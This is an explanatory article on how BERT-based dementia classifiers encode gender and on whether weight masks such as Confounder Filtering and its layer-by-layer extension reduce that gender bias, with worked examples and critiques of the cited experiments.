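# Where a transformer holds protected-attribute information, and why masking its classification head does not remove it

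## Transformer classifiers, protected attributes and fairness gaps

A transformer is a neural network that turns each element of a sequence, such as each word of a text, into a list of numbers, then revises those numbers in stages, using the other elements at every stage. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Developers have since used it to build classifiers for text, speech and images. Some of their classifications matter a good deal to the person concerned, such as whether a recording suggests dementia or whether a CV suits a job.

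A protected attribute is a property of a person, such as gender, race or age, on which a decision should not depend. Leaving the attribute out of the data does not stop a classifier from using it, because other features often predict it well enough. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these redundant encodings. Some remedies instead set to zero the weights in the trained network that respond most to the attribute. Judging such a remedy requires some knowledge of what the weights are and a way to measure whether the decisions became fairer.

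### One sentence through BERT-base

Researchers usually test BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). It is tiny by current standards, but its layout is still in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents that layout as a basic pattern for fast classifiers.

The model splits a sentence such as "The boy is reaching for a cookie" into tokens (words, or pieces of rarer words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) and puts a special classification token in front. It looks up each token in an embedding matrix, W_emb, which supplies a vector of 768 numbers. To this it adds a second vector for the token's position and a third that shows which text the token belongs to when the input is a pair. No information has passed between the tokens yet, so the vector for "boy" would be the same however the sentence continued.

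Twelve layers follow, identical in layout but each with its own weights. The first half of a layer is attention, which moves information between tokens. Three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, a function named softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the token receives the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

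Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. BERT-base does this twelve times side by side, in twelve attention heads that work with 64 numbers each, and a fourth matrix, W_O, combines their results into one vector of 768. In this way the vector for "reaching" can take in something of "boy" and "cookie".

The second half of the layer, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately. W_1 expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinear function transforms them, and W_2 reduces them back to 768.

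Each half of a layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so a running sum travels up the network, and a normalisation step rescales the total after every addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and point out that whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They studied text-generating transformers and left normalisation aside, so their account only approximates BERT. Still, it means a trace of the speaker's gender can enter near the bottom of the network and affect the decision only at the top.

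After layer 12, the classifier keeps only the classification token's vector. The classification head is one matrix, W_cls, with a row of 768 weights for each label. Multiplying the vector by each row gives a score for each label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Everything below the classification head is the encoder. Its upper layers are near the classification head, and its lower layers are near the embeddings.

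The sizes of these parts are very unequal:

| Part | Matrices | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | W_emb | about 23 million |
| Attention, in each layer | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O | about 2.4 million |
| Feed-forward block, in each layer | W_1, W_2 | about 4.7 million |
| Classification head, two labels | W_cls | 1,536 |

The twelve layers together have about 85 million weights, and the whole model has about 110 million. Roughly one in 70,000 of the model's weights is in the classification head.

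### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT gets its weights from two rounds of training. In the first, called pre-training, Devlin and colleagues trained the model without human labels on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text.

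The second round of training is fine-tuning. A developer adds a new classification head and trains the model further on labelled examples of the task. This adjusts every weight in the model, down to the embeddings, but takes little computation. Any result in the BERT paper could be replicated in at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors.

A link between gender and a label can therefore come from either pre-training or fine-tuning. In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) call bias from pre-training "intrinsic" and bias from the fine-tuning data "extrinsic". A developer can, at least in principle, rebalance the fine-tuning data, but usually has no control over the pre-training.

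### How gender becomes a confounder

Dementia detection shows how the extrinsic kind arises. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base to detect dementia from speech transcripts. One of their two sources was the Pitt Corpus of DementiaBank, in which people describe the Cookie Theft picture. According to *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia*, the drawing shows a mother and her two children busy in a kitchen, and speakers describe it in as much detail as they can.

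A confounder is a variable linked to both the input and the label, which a model can use as a shortcut. Gender is plausibly a confounder here. It may be linked to the label, since *Global Burden of Alzheimer's disease and other dementias in adults* estimates that 31.7 million women and 17.2 million men aged 65 and over were living with dementia in 2021. It may also be linked to the input, if men and women word their descriptions differently. Clarke, Bedetti and colleagues (2025) considered this possibility in *Investigating sex differences in connected speech across the Alzheimer's disease spectrum*, training separate classifiers for men and women on the descriptions of 751 people.

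Suppose the women in a training set have dementia more often than the men. Any phrase more common among the women then helps predict the label, even if it has nothing to do with memory or thinking. Because training reduces prediction error, the model learns to treat such phrases as signs of dementia and gives a healthy woman who uses them a higher score.

The counts that Sheng and colleagues give for their two corpora show how accidental such a link can be. In DementiaBank, 126 of 183 women (69%) and 66 of 107 men (62%) had dementia. In the Carolinas Conversation Collection, a set of interviews about health and daily life, 103 of 323 transcripts from women (32%) and 29 of 71 from men (41%) came from people with dementia. The association is mild in both, and it points in opposite directions. (The gender labels are themselves a little rough: those for DementiaBank come from the participants'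 reported biological sex.)

Age, like gender, could confound results on this data. *Beyond Individual Features* reports a mean age of 71.3 years in the dementia group and 64.2 among the healthy controls for the Pitt Corpus transcripts, and a seven-year difference may well affect how people talk. Recent audits of dementia classifiers therefore look at several attributes. Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, compared performance by gender, age and depression status, while *The Voice of Equity* (2026) added education and language.

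### Measuring the gap between groups

Researchers have several definitions of fairness to choose from, and the definitions can disagree about the same classifier. An invented example makes this concrete. A classifier screens 100 women and 100 men for dementia:

| | With dementia | Of these, flagged | Without dementia | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 48 | 40 | 10 |
| Men | 40 | 32 | 60 | 6 |

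Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. Here it flags 58 of 100 women and 38 of 100 men, a gap of 0.20. But a perfect classifier would flag 60 women and 40 men, which is also a gap of 0.20. One of Hardt and colleagues' objections to statistical parity is that it rules out a perfect classifier when the condition is more common in one group.

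They propose equalized odds instead. Among people who have the condition, both groups should have the same chance of being flagged (the true positive rate), and the same should hold among people who do not have it (the false positive rate). The invented classifier meets the first requirement, since 48 of 60 and 32 of 40 are both 0.80. It fails the second because it wrongly flags 10 of 40 healthy women, a rate of 0.25, and 6 of 60 healthy men, a rate of 0.10. The absolute difference between these two rates, 0.15, is the false positive rate gap.

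Sheng and colleagues use this gap as their main fairness measure because the proportion of each gender with dementia varies across their test sets. They also report statistical parity, but only on a test set where dementia is equally common among women and men, so the objection above does not apply.

The makeup of the training data has a large effect on such measures. Leteno and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The average equalized-odds gap between men and women was 0.42 with the data's natural gender imbalance (more than 90% of the nurses are women) and 0.13 after they balanced the genders within each occupation.

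A classifier can have no fairness gap and still be useless. If it flags nobody, for example, its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Masking experiments therefore report a measure of accuracy next to the gap, usually the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 80 of 96 in the example. Recall is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, 80 of 100. Lowering the score needed for a flag raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that for random guessing the area equals the share of positive cases, which is 0.5 for balanced data.

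McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting a mistake raises AUPRC more when it involves high-scoring cases. This matters for fairness because a group in which the condition is common has more of those cases. In simulations with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, choosing models by AUPRC favoured the first group, and in one version the ranking within the second group got worse. Results on real data were mixed when the two groups' rates were similar and clearer when they differed widely. A steady AUPRC after masking could therefore hide worse performance for the group in which the condition is rarer.

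### Confounding shift

A classifier that uses gender as a shortcut for detecting dementia loses little overall accuracy until the link between gender and dementia changes. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) named this change confounding shift, which they define as a difference between training and test data in how the label depends on the confounder. They mention two ordinary causes. A small training set can contain a link by chance, and a real link can drift over time.

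Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, found a convenient way to dial the shift up and down. Their confounder was the source of a clinical note, but the same ratio works for gender:

α = P(dementia | female) / P(dementia | male)

Let half of the people be women and let half of all the people have dementia. The two conditional probabilities must then average one half, so they add up to 1, and

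P(dementia | female) = α / (1 + α),  P(dementia | male) = 1 / (1 + α).

When α = 3, 75% of the women and 25% of the men have dementia. When α = 1/3, these percentages are swapped. Training at α = 3 and testing at α = 1/3 therefore reverses the link between gender and dementia. The totals don't show this change because both data sets contain as many women as men and as many people with dementia as without.

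The crudest possible shortcut is a rule that flags every woman and no man. It is right 75% of the time at α = 3 and 25% of the time at α = 1/3. Its false positive rate gap is 1 in both settings, because it flags every healthy woman and no healthy man. The rule is just as unfair before the shift, but the unfairness is visible in its accuracy only afterwards.

A full reversal is a harsh stress test, since the natural ratios in the two dementia corpora are about 1.12 and 0.78. Smaller shifts still reduce performance, though, and guarding against them can too. Ding and colleagues compared an ordinary logistic regression with one that took the source of the note into account during training and averaged over the possible sources at test time. With text embeddings, the adjusted model's AUPRC was 0.04 to 0.06 higher where the link was most strongly reversed. It was 0.01 to 0.02 lower where the test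 data exaggerated the original link, because the shortcut still helped the ordinary model there.

### Three meanings of "mask"

A weight mask is an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as a weight matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry sets the chosen weights to zero. For example, the mask (1, 0, 1) changes the row (0.8, −0.3, 1.1) to (0.8, 0, 1.1). The change is the same for every input.

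An attention mask blocks tokens without changing the model's learned weights. It sets selected attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the blocked tokens contribute nothing to the average. Vaswani and colleagues used a mask to prevent their translation model from using words it had yet to produce.

"Masking" can also mean hiding the attribute in the input data, for instance by replacing "she" and "he" with a neutral word. Redundant encodings limit what this can achieve, and the Cookie Theft transcripts contain almost no obvious words to hide, because "she" normally refers to the mother in the drawing, whoever is speaking.

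The following sections cover weight masks, as well as activations (the numbers that a particular input produces inside the network) where these are relevant to what a weight mask can do.

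## Masking only the classification head

Confounder Filtering, which the later layer-by-layer masks build on, changes only the top of a network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Fair Deep Learning Prediction for Healthcare Applications with Confounder Filtering* for medical scans and recordings of brain activity, where the confounder might be the patient's gender or a property of the equipment.

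The method grew out of *Select-Additive Learning*, which two of them had helped to design. Wang, Meghawat and colleagues (2016) trained networks to judge from video whether a speaker was expressing a positive or negative opinion. The training set had few speakers, so a network could learn to associate glasses with negative opinions just because the speakers who wore them were negative. To prevent this, they used a second, small network to find the entries of the representation that depended on the speaker's identity. They then added random noise to those entries and retrained the classifier, which learned to rely on the others. Accuracy rose in 19 of 21 comparisons.

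The classifier had learned to rely less on the speaker's identity, but that information was still in the representation. Wang and colleagues measured how distinctly the utterances formed clusters, and the clusters by speaker became 3 to 13% more distinct, while those by sentiment became 15 to 72% more distinct.

According to Wu and colleagues, the noise made this method unstable and hard to tune. They kept the separation between the representation and the classifier but replaced the noise with a mask.

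### The procedure

The network has a representation learner g with weights θ and a classifier f with weights φ. In BERT-base, g would be the encoder and f the classification head. The data consist of inputs X, task labels y and confounder labels s.

1. Train the whole network on the task by minimising a cost c, which measures prediction error:

   θ̂, φ̂ = argmin c(y, f(g(X; θ); φ))

2. Hold θ̂ fixed and, starting from φ̂, train the classifier to predict the confounder:

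   φ̃ = argmin c(s, f(g(X; θ̂); φ)), minimising over φ only

3. For each weight in the classifier, average the absolute size of its updates over the n steps of this second training:

   πᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ |Δφᵢ,ₜ|

4. Build a mask with Mᵢ = 0 where πᵢ is above a threshold τ and Mᵢ = 1 elsewhere. Multiply it into the weights from step 1:

   φ̂′ = φ̂ ⊗ M

(The published formula for step 2 has y in place of s. This must be a slip, because the text describes training on the confounder.)

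The final classifier, f(g(X; θ̂); φ̂′), uses the weights that the network learned for the task, minus the masked ones. It does not use the weights φ̃ from step 2, since the second training serves only to rank the weights.

Wu and colleagues set τ so that the mask removes the top 20 to 25% of weights. In a two-label classification head on BERT-base, that would be 307 to 384 weights, and the encoder would stay unchanged.

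One practical advantage is that y and s can come from different people. A hospital might have scans with diagnoses but no record of gender, while another collection has gender but no diagnoses. Step 1 can use the hospital's scans and step 2 the other collection.

### A worked example with five weights

This example uses a classification head with a single row of five weights, where a score above zero means "dementia". In the table below, the second column gives invented weights after training on the task. The next three columns show how each weight changes during three steps of training on gender.

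| Weight | Task value | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | π | Mask | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.06 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.04 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.6 |

The top 20% of five weights is one weight, so the mask removes weight 3.

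Suppose the encoder represents a healthy woman as (0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1) and a healthy man as (0.5, 1, −1, 1, 1). They differ only in the third number. Before masking, her score is 0.45 − 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.45 and his is −0.95, so the classifier wrongly flags her and correctly clears him. After masking, both score −0.25, so the classifier clears both.

The formula for π gives the average size of a weight's steps, regardless of their direction, although Wu and colleagues describe π as the frequency with which a weight changes. Weight 4 moves up, down and up again and ends only 0.03 from where it started, yet its π is more than twice that of weight 5, which drifts steadily and ends 0.06 away.

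### The four experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four medical data sets, but not on any transformers. Most of the networks were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, and one was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step.

In two of the tests, five convolutional networks (AlexNet, CifarNet, LeNet, VGG16 and VGG19) classified scans as showing a healthy or a diseased organ. The confounder was image contrast for the lung CT scans and gender for the brain tumour scans. Wu and colleagues report a clear overall improvement in accuracy, although VGG19 got worse at detecting brain tumours.

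The brain data have a more serious problem because, according to the paper, the healthy brains come from MRI scans and the tumours from CT scans. A network could therefore separate the two classes by recognising the type of scan, without learning anything about tumours, and a mask aimed at gender would not remove that shortcut. The lung data have a milder version of this problem, because the healthy scans have 1.25 mm slices and the diagnostic scans of diseased lungs have 3 to 6 mm slices.

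In the third test, a network had to outline the right ventricle of the heart, with the individual patient as the confounder. Accuracy rose from 0.9477 to 0.9565 on patients the network had not seen. However, the ventricle takes up only 5% of the pixels. If the figure is ordinary pixel accuracy, a network that marked no ventricle at all would score about 0.95. (This network also had no classification head in the usual sense, and Wu and colleagues tracked the weights of a layer in the middle.)

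The last test used brain recordings (EEG) from ten students to detect whether a video was confusing them. The confounder was again the individual student. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.0% in five-fold cross-validation, which trains and tests five times on different splits of the data. The five test sets had 20 examples each, so the gain amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers out of 100.

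These are small gains on small data sets, and it is hard to tell what caused them, because setting weights to zero can reduce overfitting whichever weights are chosen. Masking the same number of randomly chosen weights would have been a useful control, but Wu and colleagues compared their method only with unmasked models.

The experiments also do not measure fairness, despite the paper's title. Wu and colleagues report only task accuracy and never compare error rates between women and men. They reason that a network that generalises better will also be fairer to minority groups, which may often be true. Gender is the only protected attribute among their confounders.

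### Two premises

Confounder Filtering depends on two assumptions. The first is that the weights the task needs are mostly different from the weights that respond to the confounder. Otherwise, masking the shortcut also damages performance on the task.

The second is that f is the right place to cut the confounder's influence. Wu and colleagues' main argument for this is that unfair predictions come mostly from an association between the classifier and the origin of the data. On this view, g can still represent gender as long as f does not use it.

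The second premise is demanding. In the worked example, gender affected only the third number of the representation. If it also affected the fourth, making it 1 for the woman and 0 for the man, removing weight 3 would still leave a gap of 0.3 between their scores. A real representation has hundreds of numbers, and the mask leaves at least three quarters of the classifier's weights in place. Sheng and colleagues later tried the method on BERT and concluded that masking the classification head alone was insufficient.

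To support the first premise, Wu and colleagues plot how much training updates eight weights from the top layer. One row of squares shows training on the task and the other shows training on the confounder, with darker squares for weights that were updated more. The darkest squares are in different positions in the two rows, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the two kinds of training act on different weights. They give a similar plot for the EEG network.

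This is very weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of eight weights would still have different top weights seven times out of eight. The premise requires an overlap well below chance, measured over all the weights. If the rankings were merely unrelated, masking the top 25% of weights for the confounder would also remove, on average, a quarter of the top weights for the task. Sheng and colleagues measured the overlap in BERT, layer by layer.

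### A weight that moves may not have carried the attribute

Even if both premises hold, a large update in step 3 shows only that changing a weight helps the classifier learn gender. The mask is supposed to remove gender's influence on the decision about dementia, and the weight may not have contributed to that influence.

For a simple classification head the gap is easy to see in the mathematics. With one row of weights, the usual cross-entropy cost and plain gradient descent, a single training example changes weight i by

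Δφᵢ = η (s − p) hᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, p is the current predicted probability that the person is a woman, and hᵢ is the i-th number in the representation. A weight's current value affects its update only through p, which is the same for all the weights. If two numbers in the representation were always equal, their weights would receive identical updates, even if the task model relied heavily on one and gave the other a weight of zero.

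If weight 3 in the worked example had been 0.01 after training on the task, instead of 0.7, the scores of the healthy woman and the healthy man would differ by 0.02, and the task model would hardly be using gender. Training on this pair would still move weight 3 the most, because only the third number distinguishes them, so the mask would remove a weight that had almost no effect on the task model's scores.

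The mask can also make the opposite error. A weight of 5 on a number that differs by only 0.2 between women and men adds 1.0 to the gap between their scores. But training on gender may hardly change that weight, because the number differs so little, and the mask would then miss it.

In a head like this there is no need to guess from the updates. Let dᵢ be the average of hᵢ among healthy women minus its average among healthy men. The average gap in score between the two groups is then exactly

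φ̂₁d₁ + φ̂₂d₂ + … + φ̂ₖdₖ

where k is the number of weights, and each term is what one weight contributes. In the original example the third term is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is the whole gap. Step 2 tells us about the d's, roughly speaking, but the contribution also depends on the φ̂'s.

Several studies of language models suggest that the size of the updates is also a poor guide to which weights matter deeper in a network, where there is no such simple sum. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, and looked for the few weights that accounted for its new skill. They copied the fine-tuned values of a small set of weights into the original pre-trained model and tested it on the task. A set chosen by optimisation, with at most 0.01% of the weights, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned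 accuracy. Sets of the same size made up of the weights that had changed most did much worse.

Movement was of some use in that study. The optimisation started from the most-moved weights and its final choice agreed with them in many places, though some of that agreement comes from starting there. A tiny set of weights was enough with plain gradient descent, but not with AdamW unless Panigrahi and colleagues added a penalty on movement. AdamW rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which tends to even out the steps, so their size is probably less informative. Sheng and colleagues used AdamW to fine-tune BERT.

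Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, compared a general language model with a version specialised in mathematics. They ranked the rows of the weight matrices by how much the weights differed between the models, and separately by how much the rows' outputs differed on, for example, English mathematics problems. The top 1% of the two rankings overlapped by 3.8 to 5.6%, depending on the language and subject, compared with 1% expected by chance. The rankings are therefore only weakly related, and neither is a ground truth.

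In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by deciding in advance where a model would store information. They trained language models on the personal details of invented people, and training on each group of people could change only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied methods for making a model forget such details and checked whether the methods had changed the weights that stored them. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515. It suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a method that was given the storage locations, which scored 0.915.

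Forgetting a fact is a different task from learning to predict gender, so the result does not apply directly to Confounder Filtering. But it shows that training can change a model's behavior almost completely while the pattern of weight changes reveals almost nothing about where the information was.

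## Extending the mask down through the layers

Confounder Filtering keeps the encoder fixed while it trains the network on the confounder, so every weight it finds is in the classification head. Sheng and colleagues suspected that in a transformer this misses many of the weights that respond most to gender, because fine-tuning changes all the layers. They still ranked weights by the size of their updates, despite the weaknesses of that ranking, but repeated the procedure with more and more of the network free to change. They call this method the Extended Confounding Filter.

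### Unequal performance for women and men

Before masking anything, they checked whether a dementia classifier performs differently for women and men. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each corpus and computed AUPRC separately for each group, using five-fold cross-validation repeated three times. They did this with the original data and again after discarding examples to balance the data.

| Corpus | Difference in AUPRC, original data | Difference in AUPRC, balanced data |
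|---|---|---|
| DementiaBank | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Carolinas Conversation Collection | 0.152 | 0.102 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and Sheng and colleagues conclude that gender confounds the task however the genders are distributed.

The differences on the original data are hard to interpret, because AUPRC depends on how common dementia is in a group. In DementiaBank, random guessing would score about 0.69 for the women and 0.62 for the men. Balancing should remove this problem, and the differences persisted. But they still show only that the classifier ranks one gender's transcripts better than the other's. That could happen without any shortcut, for instance if dementia changed the way women describe the picture more than it changed the way men do. (The significance tests are also a little generous, since the 15 scores in each comparison come from heavily overlapping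 training sets.)

The experiments with confounding shift are better evidence. The unmasked model's AUPRC was highest when dementia was equally common among women and men, and it fell as the training data skewed toward dementia in one gender and the test data skewed toward dementia in the other. A model that used gender as a shortcut would produce this pattern.

### The procedure

The Extended Confounding Filter works as follows:

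1. Fine-tune BERT-base to detect dementia, and save the weights.
2. Starting from the saved weights, train the model to predict gender, with only the classification head free to change. After each batch, record how far each weight moved.
3. In the matrix that was free to change, find the 15% of weights that moved most. Set those weights to zero in the saved dementia model, and test it.
4. Go back to the saved weights and repeat steps 2 and 3 with layer 12 free as well, then layer 11, and so on down to layer 1. In the last round, free the token embeddings too.

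There are 14 rounds in total. The first is the same as the original Confounder Filtering, except that the original masks removed 20 to 25% of the weights. In each layer, the mask covers the four attention matrices and the two feed-forward matrices.

The 15% threshold applies to each matrix separately. If training on gender changed the weights of layer 12 a lot and those of layer 3 very little, both layers would still lose 15% of their weights. The size of a layer's mask therefore does not indicate how strongly that layer responds to gender.

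Each round also has its own gender training. When only the top two layers can change, all the adaptation happens in them, but when the whole network can change, some of it can happen in the lower layers. The weights that change most in layer 12 may therefore differ between rounds, so two neighbouring rounds can differ by more than the mask on one extra layer.

For the gender training, Sheng and colleagues used only speakers without dementia, so that the model would learn from texts representative of gender differences. This is sensible, but it leaves only 98 transcripts from DementiaBank, 57 from women and 41 from men. A model with 110 million weights can probably memorise that many, so some of the weights that changed most may reflect individual speakers rather than gender.

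### The data and the shifts

Sheng and colleagues took the last transcript of each of 290 speakers from DementiaBank. The 394 transcripts from the Carolinas Conversation Collection come from only 70 people, an average of about 5.6 each. The researchers also considered a third corpus, ADReSS, but left it out because it was too small.

For every setting they sampled 480 training examples, 120 validation examples and 150 test examples, always with equal numbers of women and men and with dementia in half the examples. They trained at five values of α, the ratio of dementia prevalence among women to that among men, and tested each model at 1/α. The last two columns of this table follow from the size of the test set:

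| α in training | Women with dementia, training | Men with dementia, training | Healthy women, test | Healthy men, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 83% | 12 or 13 | 62 or 63 |
| 0.33 | 25% | 75% | about 19 | about 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 37 or 38 | 37 or 38 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | about 56 | about 19 |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 62 or 63 | 12 or 13 |

The validation set had the same α as the training set, and Sheng and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest AUPRC on the validation data. Where gender predicts dementia in both sets, this selection favours a version that uses gender as a shortcut. The setup is realistic, though, since a developer usually does not know how the link between gender and dementia will change after deployment.

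Repetition is a more serious problem. The three sets together contain 750 examples, but DementiaBank supplies only 290 different transcripts. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled data contain many duplicates, which may weaken the findings. The repetition is heaviest for the rarer combinations. At α = 0.2, the training and validation sets require 250 examples of men with dementia. The Carolinas collection has 29 such transcripts, so each must appear eight or nine times on average, or more if some are held back for testing.

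The paper also describes no step to prevent one person's interviews, or copies of one transcript, from appearing in both the training and test data. If the two sets overlapped, the model could have gotten some test cases right by remembering them. A mask that lowered AUPRC might then have erased the model's memory of particular transcripts while affecting its ability to detect dementia in new speakers much less.

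### What happened at each depth

Sheng and colleagues report that masking only the classification head did not reduce the confounding enough. When they extended the mask into the upper layers, the model still detected dementia about as well as before, and its AUPRC was sometimes higher than the unmasked model's. AUPRC did not fall substantially until the mask reached the lower layers. In the last round, they masked the token embeddings, which changed performance drastically.

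The improvements may have come from the model relying less on gender, which should help because the test data reverse the link between gender and dementia at every setting except α = 1. However, as with the original method, the masks may instead have reduced overfitting, and there was no comparison with masking randomly chosen weights.

Sheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on DementiaBank with masks of 5%, 25% and 35%. With the larger masks, AUPRC fell markedly after several layers were masked. The 5% mask was enough to narrow the gap in false positive rates considerably in some settings. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the best percentage depends on the data and experimental setup.

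### Was masking the classification head really insufficient?

The layer-by-layer bar charts show only AUPRC under confounding shift. Separate plots show the false positive rate gap against the percentage of the whole network's weights that the mask removes. Another plot combines the two measures for models trained at α = 3 and tested at α = 1/3, and it includes the mask on the classification head alone.

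Showing that this mask is insufficient requires both AUPRC and the false positive rate gap. If the mask had stopped the model from using gender, AUPRC should have recovered some of what it lost under the shift. But AUPRC could also fail to recover if the mask removed useful weights along with the shortcut. The false positive rate gap is more direct evidence because it compares how often the model misclassifies healthy women and healthy men.

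In the combined plot, the Extended Confounding Filter kept a higher AUPRC than the mask on the classification head at several levels of the gap in both corpora. On DementiaBank test data in which dementia was equally common among women and men, masks that extended into the encoder also substantially reduced the difference between the two groups' predicted probabilities of dementia. This held for every α that Sheng and colleagues used in training.

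So the claim is probably right for these models, although the gap is a noisy measure here. At the combined plot's setting, the test set has about 19 healthy men, and one more false alarm among them raises their false positive rate by 0.05. At α = 5, one more would raise it by 0.08.

The gap can also narrow simply because the mask lowers everyone's scores. Suppose a model wrongly flags 25% of healthy women and 10% of healthy men, and lowering the scores halves both rates. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.075, but healthy women are still two and a half times as likely as healthy men to get a false alarm. AUPRC would not reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Sheng and colleagues plot the difference between the two rates, not the rates themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from lower scores overall.

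A 15% mask on the classification head should have little effect. With two labels, the usual cross-entropy loss moves the two rows of W_cls by equal and opposite amounts, so the weights that move most come in pairs, one in each row. Masking 230 weights removes about 115 pairs, which disconnects about 115 of the representation's 768 numbers from the decision. The other 653 numbers affect the decision as before, and any of them may also differ between women and men.

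The experiment tested a fairly weak change to the classification head. Even the 35% mask would leave about 500 of the 768 numbers connected. The results don't rule out that a different change to the same 1,536 weights could work.

### Depth or number of weights?

It is tempting to read the layer-by-layer results as a map, with gender in the upper layers, where masking does no harm, and dementia in the lower ones. The design cannot support this, because each round masks more weights as well as going deeper. Sheng and colleagues do not list the numbers, but they follow from BERT-base's dimensions:

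| Part | Tracked weights | 5% mask | 15% mask | 25% mask | 35% mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head | 1,536 | 77 | 230 | 384 | 538 |
| Each layer | 7.08 million | 0.35 million | 1.06 million | 1.77 million | 2.48 million |
| Token embeddings | 23.4 million | 1.17 million | 3.52 million | 5.86 million | 8.20 million |

The second round masks about 4,600 times as many weights as the first. By the time the 15% mask reaches layer 1, it has removed 12.7 million weights. Adding the embeddings removes another 3.5 million, a little more than three layers' worth.

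If masking 230 weights in the classification head has little effect and masking a million across the layers has more, the cause could be the location of the weights or simply their number.

The same problem affects the fall in AUPRC further down. Suppose every layer of a network is equally important, and the network detects dementia well until it loses 8% of its weights, then suddenly fails. With a 15% mask, each additional masked layer removes just under 1% of all the tracked weights. The network would still work with layers 12 to 5 masked, but would fail once layer 4 was masked too. The upper layers would look robust and the lower layers fragile, even though all the layers are equally important.

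With a 25% mask, the same network would fail at layer 8, and with a 35% mask at layer 9. With a 5% mask it would never fail, because even the last round removes only 5% of the weights. The real results are somewhat similar, since larger masks caused a marked fall after fewer layers. If the fall marked a fixed boundary between layers that matter for dementia and layers that don't, it should have stayed in roughly the same place for every mask size.

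The number of weights removed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because which weights a mask removes clearly matters too. The same paper introduces the Dual Filter, which chooses weights by comparing training on gender with training on dementia. At similar percentages of removed weights, two of the Dual Filter's three masks reduced AUPRC less than the Extended Confounding Filter did. But this comparison does not show how much of the Extended Confounding Filter's effect depends on which layers it masks and how much on the number of weights it removes.

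Damage can also build up from one layer to the next. When the mask reaches layer 2, the ten layers above it have already lost 15% of their weights, and they now receive altered input. The same mask on layer 2 alone might have done little harm. Sheng and colleagues masked layers only from the top down and left other combinations of frozen and free layers to future work. Masking from the bottom up would be an informative check. If the network still failed only once most layers were masked, the fall would depend mainly on how many weights were missing.

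Even a perfectly controlled fall in AUPRC would show only that the masked weights were useful for detecting dementia, not where the model holds gender information. If layer 2 had nothing to do with gender, the procedure would still zero the 15% of its weights that moved most during gender training, and dementia detection might well get worse. Locating gender information requires measuring it, for example by testing whether a probe can still detect it after each round.

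The robustness of the upper layers is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that the weights that respond to gender there are mostly different from those needed for dementia, that the upper layers contribute little to this task, or that other weights can compensate for the masked ones. Information about dementia or gender that the lower layers have added to the residual stream can still reach the classification head when a mask weakens the layers above.

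### Why the embeddings are so sensitive

Sheng and colleagues found that removing even a small fraction of the embedding weights had a drastic effect, and they call for more research into why. The way the mask selects weights in the embedding matrix may be part of the reason.

Training on a set of transcripts changes the rows of the embedding matrix for tokens that occur in them. The other rows receive no signal from the data and barely change, so the embedding weights that change most must be in the rows for words the speakers used.

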